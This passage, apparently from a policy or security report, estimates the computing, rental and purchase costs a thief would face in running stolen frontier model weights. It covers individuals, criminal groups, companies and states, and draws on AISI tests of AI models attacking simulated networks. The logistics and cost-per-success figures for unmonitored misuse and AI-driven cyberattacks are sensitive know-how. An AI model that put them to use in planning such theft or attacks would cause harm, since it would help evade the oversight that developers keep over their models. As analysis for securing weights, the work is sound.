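DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, or 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the input. That total is the average number of accelerators multiplied by 24 hours and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so it excludes staff, training and research, and isn't what DeepSeek actually spent on its machines. It also leaves out servers that the service didn't need at night, which DeepSeek moved to research and training. A thief who had no other use for those servers and rented all 278 around the clock at the same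 rent would pay about $107,000 a day, 23% more.

DeepSeek also calculated that it would earn $562,027 a day, more than six times the cost, if it charged R1's price for every token. Actual revenue was much lower, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) attributes to V3's lower price, the free website and app, and nighttime discounts. The account combines the two models, so it doesn't show what either cost to run.

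Outsiders have since matched DeepSeek's throughput with public software. The SGLang team generated 22,300 tokens a second per server on 96 H100s, and the vLLM team reports 2,200 a second per H200, or 17,600 for eight. These were tests, not public services with demand that varies over the day, but they suggest that a thief with dozens of accelerators could serve a stolen model almost as cheaply as its developer does, if the model's design is close enough to DeepSeek's for the same software to work.

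The newer V4 Pro is harder to serve. LMSYS's figure of 6,080 tokens a second per server is about 40% of what DeepSeek reported in 2025, although the H20's weaker arithmetic may account for some of the difference. The conversations on DeepSeek's service were also short, averaging about 5,000 tokens in the cache for each token written. Programs that work on long tasks keep far more tokens there.

### How many agents can run at once

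An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop. It chooses a step, uses a tool such as a code editor or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next step. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 2,783 hours of responding to requests, the agents wrote 187 million tokens, read 2.34 billion new ones and reused 52.6 billion from the cache.

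For each hour of activity, an agent therefore writes about 67,000 tokens and reads about 840,000 that are not in the cache. This averages 19 written and 234 read per second. The rates are low partly because the agents spend about 60% of the time waiting for their tools. Much of the reading is avoidable, because the services had often deleted a conversation's cache by the time the user replied and had to read the same text again. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this caused 3.8 times as much reading as there was new text.

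Memory is the first limit on how much work an isolated server can do. After loading V4 Pro's weights, LMSYS's single server had room for one conversation of a million tokens but not two. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports a median context of 136,000 tokens in the TraceLab data, so the server could hold between 7 and 15 agents with contexts of that length. The example model, stored at 0.56 bytes per parameter, would leave nearly three times as much room on a server with eight H200s. If its cache is as compact as V4 Pro's, which Mistral hasn't shown, that server could hold perhaps 20 to 40 agents.

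A larger installation can run more agents per server by using separate servers for reading and writing. One of LMSYS's writing servers holds 128 agents, with 16 conversations of about 128,000 tokens on each accelerator. But an H20 server reads only about 8,200 tokens a second at that length, enough for 35 agents, so the 128 agents also need between three and four reading servers. Counting both kinds of server, the average is about 27 agents per server. It would be about 73 if H200 servers did the reading at the estimated 40,000 tokens a second. Both estimates assume steady demand, and a real operator would need spare capacity for busy periods and unusually long conversations.

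| Installation | Main limit | Active agents per eight-accelerator server |
|---|---|---|
| One H20 server, V4 Pro | memory for conversations | 7–15 |
| One H200 server, example model at 0.56 bytes | memory for conversations | perhaps 20–40 |
| Many H20 servers, V4 Pro | reading speed | about 27 |
| Many H200 servers, model with 49 billion active parameters | memory and reading speed | about 73 |

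These agents would work at a normal speed. The commercial services in the TraceLab data had median speeds of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, benchmarks how many agents a system can run on V4 Pro, and the benchmark's lowest service level is 20 tokens a second.

The figures in the table are for agents that are always active. When people supervise agents, the agents spend most of their time waiting for them. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, human thinking took up 92% of the time. With supervised agents, a server could support many more open sessions if it can store the idle conversations elsewhere and retrieve them quickly. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) found that the median coding session lasts 36 minutes and that sessions compete for memory throughout. They made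 sessions finish up to 3.5 times sooner by predicting which conversations would resume soonest and keeping those in fast memory.

The tools that agents use also need hardware. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and the environments they run in caused at least as much delay as the model. The isolated environment where an agent runs its programs needed up to 28 GB of ordinary memory. Ten such agents could need 280 GB at their peak, which a few ordinary rented servers can supply.

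Agents are barely practical without accelerators. The computer with ordinary memory, which reads 50 tokens a second and writes 2 to 4, would take about 9 to 13 hours to do what an agent in the TraceLab data did in one hour.

If a server costs $16 an hour, a thief would pay $1.60 per agent-hour when running ten agents on it and $16 when running only one. At the developers' published prices, the work that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have cost about $40,400, or $14.50 per agent-hour, so a thief running one agent would pay slightly more than an ordinary customer. However, the commercial models may be larger than the example model and cost more to run.

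## How much computing different uses of a stolen model need

An hour of work by an agent on a stolen model might cost the thief $1.60 to $16. Whether that is cheap depends on how many hours the job takes and what the thief gains from it. RAND argued in 2024 that once attackers have the weights, they need only the architecture and enough computing power for inference, and that abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is then "eminently feasible".

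RAND put the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. (Its other figure, $0.0065 per word, makes sense only as a price per thousand words.) At that rate, 300 answers of 750 words would cost about $1.50. The five-hour server rental in the earlier example cost $80. Both sums are tiny compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI technical report, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training compute levels off at about GPT-5's level while developers use a hundred times as much inference. A thief who ran the model at scale would avoid the training cost but still pay the much larger running costs, so theft would bring relatively little economic benefit.

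Ord makes an exception for thieves who want high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons. They can use a lot of inference on each task. If extra inference raises performance, more models can reach the level they need, including models that are cheaper or easier to steal than the best one.

The exception is new in the October 2025 report. In the February paper, Ord wrote that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights, and in October he changed this to "somewhat" reduce. He mentioned in February that someone might use 100,000 times the normal inference on a small number of important tasks, but he raised this as a problem for laws that regulate models by their training compute and didn't present it as a reason to guard weights.

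### What theft saves

Ord's argument is easy to put into numbers. Let T be the training cost that the thief avoids and R the cost of running the model for as long as the thief wants it. The share of the total cost that theft saves is

T ÷ (T + R)

The table applies this to three uses. The service is DeepSeek's in February 2025, which would have cost about $32 million a year at its published daily rate. The first training cost is the figure reported for GPT-4, and the second is hypothetical, for a more expensive model.

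| Use | Running cost | Saved if training cost $78 million | Saved if training cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers | $80 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| DeepSeek's service for a year | $32 million | 71% | 97% |
| The same service with 100 times the inference | $3.2 billion | 2% | 24% |

The bottom row is Ord's scenario, and it supports his conclusion. But the conclusion depends on his assumptions. Even in his scenario, theft saves a quarter of the cost if training was expensive enough. Without the hundredfold increase in inference, theft saves most of the cost in the first year.

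RAND and Ord address partly different questions. RAND asks whether a thief could run the model at all, while Ord asks how much a large operator would gain by stealing it. Someone who wants 300 answers would not have spent $78 million on training a model, so avoiding that cost means little to them. They benefit instead from using a model that nobody monitors.

The two do conflict on how much it matters to protect the weights of the best models. A thief could often use an open-weight model instead, so the benefit of theft depends on how much better the stolen model is. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. A user needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.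 Ord's February rule of thumb implies nearly the same rate.

Suppose the best open model had a tenth of the training compute of the stolen one. Someone with a job that costs $80 on the stolen model could spend $2,000 to do it on the open model, if extra inference worked well for that job. A company with running costs of $32 million a year would need $800 million to get the same quality from the open model. For the company, good weights save running costs as well as training costs, and Ord's comparison omits the saving in running costs. In his scenario this saving would shrink, because training compute has levelled off and open models have time to catch up. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers will keep increasing training compute.

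Inference bills are rising partly because models now complete larger tasks, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a model uses a hundred times as many tokens because it does a hundred times as much work, a thief gets the extra work too. Rising bills therefore don't settle how much limited hardware would constrain a thief.

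Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that more inference can't always replace better weights. In one test, models attempt a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with a budget of 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and the older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. An even older model, Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before reaching the token limit.

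### What hard tasks have cost

Token counts for agents can be misleading because an agent rereads its whole conversation at every step. In Zhu and colleagues' data on coding agents, text reused from the cache made up 95% of all tokens, and an agent processed about 20 million tokens in total per hour of activity. At the developers' published prices, these tokens cost an average of 73 cents per million.

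AISI's token budgets seem to have a similar mix. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on the simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which is 85 cents per million tokens. Such an attempt is therefore roughly equivalent to five agent-hours. The same attempt costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thief who ran ten agents on a single server would pay about $8 for those five agent-hours, so DeepSeek charges much less than a thief would pay to run a model like V4 Pro on a small scale.

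Ignoring the mix of reused, newly read and written tokens leads to large errors. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley discusses an estimate of $12,500 for one attempt with Mythos Preview. The estimate priced all 100 million tokens at Anthropic's output rate of $125 per million, and Crosley calls it a ceiling. With the mix in Zhu and colleagues' data, the newly read and written tokens would cost about $150, plus whatever Anthropic charges for the reused tokens.

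Shorter tasks cost less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum of $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last few points cost much more than the first few.

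According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. The last figure may be high, because AISI also finds that tokens rise at most roughly in proportion to the human time, and a working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour. Agents needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to finish the 20-hour network test, and one model used up to a billion to make progress on rebuilding software, a task that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens would take about 50 agent-hours, which would cost about $80 on a server shared by ten agents.

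Research problems can cost far more, mainly because most attempts fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, which models must solve with proofs that a computer program can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models solved none.

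Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and solved three more problems. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A thief who doesn't know which problems the model can solve would have to pay for the failures too.

These costs use the developers' standard prices, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra's two solutions in the main test cost about $15 per hour of work, nearly the same as the $14.50 per agent-hour in Zhu and colleagues' data. At $15 an hour, $220,000 would pay for about 15,000 agent-hours. A server running ten agents would take about 60 days to do that much work and cost roughly $23,000. This estimate is loose because Astra may need more hardware than the models in the earlier examples and could also hand parts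 of a problem to extra agents.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which the company's researchers asked AI agents to find out whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to a summary on the website Gaugr, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The humans chose the problem and the scoring method, which made it easy for the agents to tell whether they were making progress.

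### Four thieves

The next table estimates the computing needed for four uses of a stolen model. A server-day is one server with eight accelerators running for 24 hours. The model has 49 billion active parameters, like the example in the previous sections, and each agent uses 20 million tokens an hour. The criminal group runs ten agents on each server. The company and the state have large installations that can run 27 to 73 agents per server.

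| Thief | Assumed use | Tokens | Server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 questions, 20,000 tokens written for each | 20 million | about 1 |
| One person, more inference | the same questions, 100 attempts at each | 2 billion | about 17 |
| Criminal group | 50 agents, day and night for four weeks | 670 billion | 140 |
| Company | one agent-hour a day for each of a million customers | 20 trillion a day | 570–1,540 every day |
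| State | 30,000 agents, day and night | 14 trillion a day | 410–1,110 every day |

The tokens in the first two rows are all newly written, while most of those in the other rows are reused text, which takes much less computing to process. A larger stolen model would need more servers, and one with ten times as many active parameters might need about ten times as many.

### One person with one harmful project

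Someone who wants help with a single project needs very little computing. A server that generates 213 tokens a second for one user would finish the 20 million tokens in about 26 hours, for about $420. But the person would spend much more time reading and thinking about the answers than waiting for the model. Keeping the server available for eight hours a day over two weeks would cost about $1,800, mostly for idle time.

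A patient person might not need accelerators. At 2 to 4 tokens a second, the computer with enough ordinary memory would produce the 20 million tokens in roughly two to four months. It would be expensive, but the person wouldn't have to rent it from a provider who might ask what it was for.

Making 100 attempts at every question takes 100 times as much computation but only about 16 times as much server time, because the server can work on about 50 attempts at once. This raises the cost to about $6,600. Ord's exception applies here: if 100 attempts make a weaker model as good as the best one, the person can use a model that is free to download, and protecting the best weights does little to stop them.

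How much extra inference helps depends on the kind of question. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

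Repeated attempts help less when a model isn't told whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the very difficult academic questions mentioned earlier, submitting repeated answers added 25 points with that feedback but only 9 without it, counting a question as solved if any answer was correct. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A person without expert knowledge would have the same trouble picking the right answer out of 100, and for some harmful projects the only way to check an answer would be to carry out the work.

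For this thief, Ord's exception probably holds for questions whose answers are easy to check. It is weaker for expert advice, where a better model should help more than extra attempts. The cost of the hardware is not a major obstacle in either case. RAND's conclusion holds as long as the thief can get the software to work.

### A criminal group running agents for weeks

Fifty agents working continuously for four weeks would need five servers, or 40 accelerators. At $16 an hour per server, this would cost about $54,000. The agents would do 33,600 hours of work, enough for more than 6,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each.

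The number of successes matters more than the number of attempts. AISI recommends measuring cost per success, a metric proposed by the security company Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. That is about 17 agent-hours per success, or less than two hours on a server running ten agents. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which nearly halves the time per success.

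Real targets should be harder than AISI's simulated networks, which have no active defenders and don't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. For these reasons, AISI warns that it can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If a success against a real target took a hundred times as much work as one in the simulation, the group's 33,600 agent-hours would be enough for about 20 successes at the first version's rate, or about 40 at the newer version's. At some point, though, a defender's response would stop an attack no matter how much computing the attackers had.

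Hardware would limit a group with one server more than a group with five, but its agents would be no less capable at each task. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lets leading models complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take humans 14 hours instead of about two. One agent would use 50 million tokens in only two and a half hours, so even a small group could use the larger budget for every task it cared about.

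The group could also use an open model. AISI found that the best open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Stealing one of the best closed models would therefore give the group a lead of several months over users of open models, and this lead would be most valuable just after a large improvement such as Mythos Preview. A successful criminal group could afford $54,000, so the need for hardware would do little to remove that lead.

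### A company selling a service

A company needs more computing as it gains customers. A million customers who each use an agent for an hour a day would keep about 42,000 agents busy on average, which would take 570 to 1,540 servers. The company would need about 700 to 1,900 servers at busy times if its peak were 23% above its average, as DeepSeek's was in 2025.

At the rent assumed above, the average number of servers would cost between $80 million and $220 million a year, at least as much as GPT-4 cost to train. Theft would therefore save between a quarter and half of the combined cost of training and servers in the first year. The saving would shrink as a share of the total in later years, because the company would keep paying for servers but would have needed to train the model only once.

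Ord's argument fits this case best. A company that can afford over a thousand servers could probably afford to train its own model or adapt an open one, and the stolen weights don't reduce its need for hardware. The weights would still help it undercut the developer, which has to recover its training costs from customers. Ord's February paper gives a reason this advantage may not last. According to the estimate he used, training a model of any given quality became about four times cheaper each year. If the best models stopped improving, a stolen one would therefore quickly lose value.

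### A state automating research

The best public figure for large-scale research comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. To run as many agents, a state would need roughly 410 to 1,110 servers, or 3,300 to 8,900 accelerators. The low end of that range is below the 3,800 accelerators Mistral used to train Large 4.

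This estimate may be too high because it assumes that all the agents are as active as those in Zhu and colleagues' data. Anthropic screened more than a billion actions by its agents that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. Some agents probably spent long periods waiting for an experiment to finish. But Anthropic's models may be much larger than the example model, which would require several times as many servers.

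AI research also requires accelerators to run experiments. An agent that proposes a better way to train a model has to test it by training one, and 30,000 agents could easily propose more experiments than a few thousand accelerators can run. A state that stole the weights to catch up in AI would need enough hardware for both the agents and their experiments. Research in mathematics or software would depend less on such experiments.

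Smaller numbers of agents can already do substantial work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had produced the first such proof in September. Under the same assumptions, a thousand agents would occupy 14 to 37 servers, and a few dozen would occupy one to five.

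A state would therefore find it much easier to run a stolen model on selected research problems than to automate research as widely as the developer does. A state can afford the inference, as RAND supposed, but automating research that widely takes thousands of accelerators, which the state may want for other uses.

### The limit on copies

A developer that finishes training a model already owns the accelerators it used for training and can immediately use them to run the model. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they could run "millions" of copies. A thief gets the weights but not the accelerators, so the number of copies depends on what hardware the thief has:

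copies = accelerators × copies per accelerator

With the same software and the same kind of accelerator, a thief who has a hundredth of the developer's accelerators can run about a hundredth of the copies. If Anthropic's 30,000 research agents used all of its accelerators, the thief could run about 300, on between 4 and 11 servers. If the thief's software were half as efficient, the number would fall to about 150.

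A developer divides its accelerators among many uses, including serving customers and training the next model. A thief with a hundredth as many accelerators could use them all for one purpose and have more than a hundredth as many agents working on it as the developer does. But a very small installation loses the benefits of batching and of spreading the model over many servers, so it could run fewer copies per accelerator.

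Inference scaling reduces the number of copies anyone can run. Ord calculates that if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same accelerators can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. He notes that it may be more accurate to say that each copy works a hundred times more slowly, which reduces the work done per day by the same amount. A developer that could have run a million copies could then run the equivalent of 10,000, and a thief with a hundredth of its accelerators would go from 10,000 to 100. The thief would still have a hundredth of the developer's capacity, but 100 copies might be too few for a purpose that 10,000 would have served.

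How much this matters depends on whether the work can be divided. Epoch AI's attempts on the mathematical problems were separate, so 60 servers could have finished them in a day, while a thief with one server would get the same proofs in two months. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among several attempts helped least on tasks in which an agent makes lasting changes to its environment, such as writing software. On such tasks, a developer with a hundred times as many copies as a thief can't finish a hundred times sooner, so the thief is at less of a disadvantage.

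A thief who can run only a few copies of the model also has to choose what to use them for. The person with one project and the criminal group can give every important task as much inference as the developer would. A company can't do the same for a million customers without more servers. A state that wants to overtake the developer has to compete with it while the developer runs the same model on many more accelerators.

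## Buying and renting the machines

The rental bills so far assume $2 an hour for each accelerator, the rate DeepSeek used for February 2025, which is now too low. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, reports a median advertised price of $4.61 an hour for an H200 in November 2026. At that price, a server with eight of them costs about $37 an hour, 2.3 times the earlier $16. The five-hour rental for 300 answers rises from $80 to $184, and an hour of an agent's work rises from $1.60–$16 to $3.70–$37. A thief who keeps a whole server for one agent would pay about two and a half times as much as an ordinary customer of the commercial services.

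### The price of a server

In May 2026 the retailer Newegg listed an air-cooled server with eight B200s for $384,228 (*Supermicro 10U B200 Gold Series GPU Server (SYS-A22GA-NBRT-G1)*) and a liquid-cooled one for $414,599. Both were out of stock. A server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States that spring, according to Reuters sources quoted in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The price in China was nearly twice as high because US rules restrict sales there.

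These machines need much more power than a home or an ordinary office provides. One of Supermicro's B200 servers has six power supplies of 5,250 watts, three of them in reserve, so it can draw up to 15.75 kilowatts. Supermicro's *SYS-822GS-NBRT* (2026) describes a version with 12 heavy-duty fans and 6,600-watt supplies, which raise the maximum to 19.8 kilowatts. An American wall socket supplies less than 2 kilowatts. Nearly all the power turns into heat, so the room also needs strong cooling.

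Most buyers would put the server in a commercial data centre. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) cites an average price of $196 a month per kilowatt for such space in North America. At that price, 15.75 kilowatts would cost about $37,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the server's price.

The B200 server also has eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports, one for each accelerator, for connecting to other servers. A thief whose model fits on one server can leave these ports unused and use an ordinary network connection. Kimi K3 would require a second server and the fast network between the two.

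### Desktop machines that hold a trillion parameters

Someone who can accept slow answers has cheaper options. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory that its processor and accelerator share. It cost $4,699 in February 2026 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*). The example model, Mistral Large 4, takes up 560 GB at 0.56 bytes per parameter, so five Sparks, costing about $23,500, could hold it. K3 would need 13, costing about $61,000.

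A Spark reads its memory at about 273 GB a second. The machines have to work one at a time, so five Sparks could generate at most 10 tokens a second for one user of the example model. Thirteen Sparks running K3 could generate fewer than 5 tokens a second.

A computer with 768 GB of ordinary memory could also hold the example model. With twelve memory channels, it could generate at most about 17 tokens a second. Memory has become the expensive part. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) gives $392 as the August price of 32 GB for a home computer. At that rate, 768 GB would cost $9,400, and memory for large machines generally costs more. As a rough guess, the whole computer would cost $15,000 to $30,000.

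Workstation cards are faster but cost more. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro has 96 GB of memory, so the model would need seven of them. TechSpot reports that the price of one card in China rose during 2026 from about $7,400 to as much as $18,000. At those prices, seven cards would cost between about $52,000 and $126,000, not including the rest of the computer.

Even at their theoretical limits, the large-memory computer would need at least 14 days, and the five Sparks at least 23, to write the 20 million tokens that one person's 1,000 questions required. A rented H200 server would finish in about 26 hours for $960. The five Sparks cost as much as renting that server for 26 days, so desktop machines make financial sense only for someone who wants to use the model for many months. They may also appeal to someone who doesn't want to use a machine that another party runs.

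### Why rental prices disagree

The table gives three sets of recent hourly prices per accelerator. The second is the price list of Nebius, a cloud company specialising in accelerators, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The third comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't explain how it derives its "implied" prices.

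| Price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median on-demand listing, November 2026 (Sarı) | $3.92 | $4.61 | $7.99 | $9.32 |
| Nebius on demand, from 1 October (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Implied price, 28 November (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

Depending on the row, an H200 costs slightly more than an H100 or more than twice as much. Individual offers vary further. On 5 November, on-demand prices for an H200 ranged from $2.09 at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

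Rental prices vary partly with the terms. An on-demand customer can start and stop at will, while a spot customer pays less but the provider can take the machine back at any time. Sarı puts the typical spot discount at 46% for the group of accelerators that includes the H100 and H200, which would bring an H200 server down to about $20 an hour. Spot rental suits a thief with a list of separate questions, but it works less well if interruptions are frequent, because a large model can take more than an hour to restart.

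Customers who reserve machines commit to a rental period in advance. The median price of a B300 is $5.02 an hour reserved and $9.32 on demand, although the two samples cover different providers. For H100s the gap is only 66 cents. Amazon's cloud also rents out H100s in blocks that customers book ahead. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) gives the October price of these as $5.97 an hour, well above most on-demand offers elsewhere.

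Advertised prices also differ from what people pay. In mid-October, an index of H100 transaction prices at specialised clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers set on-demand prices and rarely change them, while large customers negotiate contracts in private. An advertised price can therefore stay the same long after the machines have run out.

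The trackers combine prices in different ways. Sarı takes the median across providers, so a small marketplace counts as much as Microsoft. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the largest clouds more weight and, for H100s, adds a survey of contract prices. The index had H100s at $2.82. S&P Global Energy is starting a daily series that separates on-demand and interruptible prices, which should make comparisons easier.

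The lowest listed price may be useless to a thief, because some listings are for single accelerators, some are for cards without the fast links that a model spread across eight cards needs, and others are out of stock. The median on-demand price is a reasonable estimate for renting one complete server for a short time. A company that rents hundreds of servers for a year would probably pay less.

### One server for a day, a month and a year

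The bills below are based on November's median prices, with each server running all the time. All three servers can hold the example model at one byte per parameter.

| Server | Day | 30 days | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | $885 | $26,600 | $323,000 |
| 8 B200s | $1,534 | $46,000 | $560,000 |
| 8 B300s | $1,789 | $53,700 | $653,000 |

Renting eight H200s for a year would cost about $146,000 at Beam's price and $966,000 at Azure's. If the thief compresses the model to 0.56 bytes per parameter, eight H100s are just enough to run it, and renting them costs about $750 a day.

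A buyer pays for the server at the start and then only for its space, power and cooling. Buying becomes cheaper after

months = purchase price ÷ (monthly rent − monthly running cost)

The B200 server costs $384,228 to buy and about $43,000 a month to rent, so nine months of rent equals the purchase price. For the B300 server, it takes 11 months. The purchase prices are from spring 2026 and the rents are from November, so if servers have become 20% more expensive since then, both periods are 20% longer.

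Other comparisons favour renting. A thief who could make do with rented H200s saves only about $23,500 a month by buying a B200 server, and recovers its price after 16 months. At the reserved rental price of $5.02, the B300 server takes 21 months to pay for itself. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a market report from China, lists an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan and gives 85,000 yuan as the highest monthly rent in the Shanghai region. At those prices, the buyer would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, even without counting electricity. SMM warns that a single offer is weak evidence about the market, but the example shows how much the payback time depends on local prices.

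A buyer who could resell the B200 server for half its price would break even with renting sooner, after four and a half months. That is still longer than the two weeks the person with one project wanted the server for, or the criminal group's four weeks, so both would rent if cost were all that mattered.

### A rack of 72 accelerators

Nvidia also sells a cabinet called the NVL72, in which fast links join 72 accelerators so that software can use them as one machine. The GB300 version has about 21,000 GB of accelerator memory, enough to hold a ten-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and leave half the memory for conversations.

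Press estimates put the GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, but the purchase orders that Data Gravity examined came to just under $5 million. That is about $69,000 per accelerator, almost the same as in a $550,000 B300 server, so linking all 72 accelerators adds little or nothing to the price of each. However, buyers have to buy the whole rack, which weighs nearly 4,000 pounds, draws 132 to 140 kilowatts and requires liquid cooling.

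Installation and network connections bring the total to about $5.7 million, and space in a suitable data centre adds about $318,000 a year. Nvidia has told large customers that prices for many of its rack systems will rise by over 15% from early 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, from the same site, puts a next-generation rack at up to $8.8 million.

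Data Gravity cites a listed rent of about $10.50 per accelerator-hour for the older GB200 version. At that price, a full rack would cost $756 an hour, $18,100 a day, $544,000 for 30 days and $6.6 million a year, and buying would be cheaper after 11 months. Long contracts cost much less. If their rates were close to the reserved price of a B300, a rack would cost $3.2 million a year and buying would take two years to pay off.

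These results assume that the rack runs day and night. Data Gravity spreads the purchase price over five years and calculates a cost of $2.56 per accelerator-hour if the rack is busy 90% of the time, or $3.84 at 60%. By the same method, an owner who used it for eight hours a day would pay about $6.90. A thief without enough work to keep a rack busy therefore has little reason to buy one.

### Whether there is anything to rent

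Someone who can afford to rent machines may still not find any available. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of accelerator, and that customers who had machines wouldn't give them up. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. When the firm looked for eight servers with H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

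The shortage had eased somewhat by November, but machines were still scarce. Sarı could confirm availability for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. The true shares may be higher, because many providers don't publish their stock. The figures also don't show how many machines each listing covers.

Some capacity in Asia became free late that month, after new US restrictions on Chinese customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) quotes Ronit Jain, whose company is building an exchange for computing capacity, as saying that data centres there were trying to find American buyers for it. Jain has a commercial interest in such trades, but his company's index shows the price of a B300 falling by 7% in about a month, to $7.19. EconoTimes reported that the price of an H200 rose by nearly 15% in a single week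 at about the same time, so the extra capacity hadn't lowered prices across the whole market.

A newcomer who looked around could probably rent one server within days in late 2026. The main risk is having to commit to a minimum term. A five-hour job costs $184 if the provider rents by the hour and $26,600 if it requires a full month.

Renting a hundred servers is harder. Most large specialised clouds prefer contracts of at least a year, and SemiAnalysis assumes in its price table that customers pay 25% in advance on terms of three months or more. A hundred H100 servers for a year would cost about $23 million at the median reserved price, with nearly $6 million due at the start. Somewhat smaller deals seem possible. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* describes a buyer in Beijing who was looking for 16 to 32 H100 servers in October, but doesn't report whether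 anyone supplied them. A thief who wants a hundred at once would probably have to wait months or rent them from several providers.

Buyers also have to wait. Supermicro quotes 8 to 10 weeks for its B200 server. For a B300 server, it estimates 2 to 3 weeks after verifying the order, and it requires the buyer to accept on-site service. On its page for a Supermicro H200 server, the reseller Viperatech gives 8 to 14 weeks for standard models and more than 20 for custom ones.

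### Who can pay

The next table applies the November price of an H200 server to the four uses of a stolen model.

| Thief | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 1,000 questions | 26 hours on one server | $960 |
| One person, 100 attempts at each question | 17 days on one server | $15,000 |
| Criminal group, 50 agents for four weeks | 5 servers | $124,000 |
| Company, a million customers | 570–1,540 servers | $184–498 million a year |
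| State, 30,000 agents | 410–1,110 servers | $132–359 million a year |

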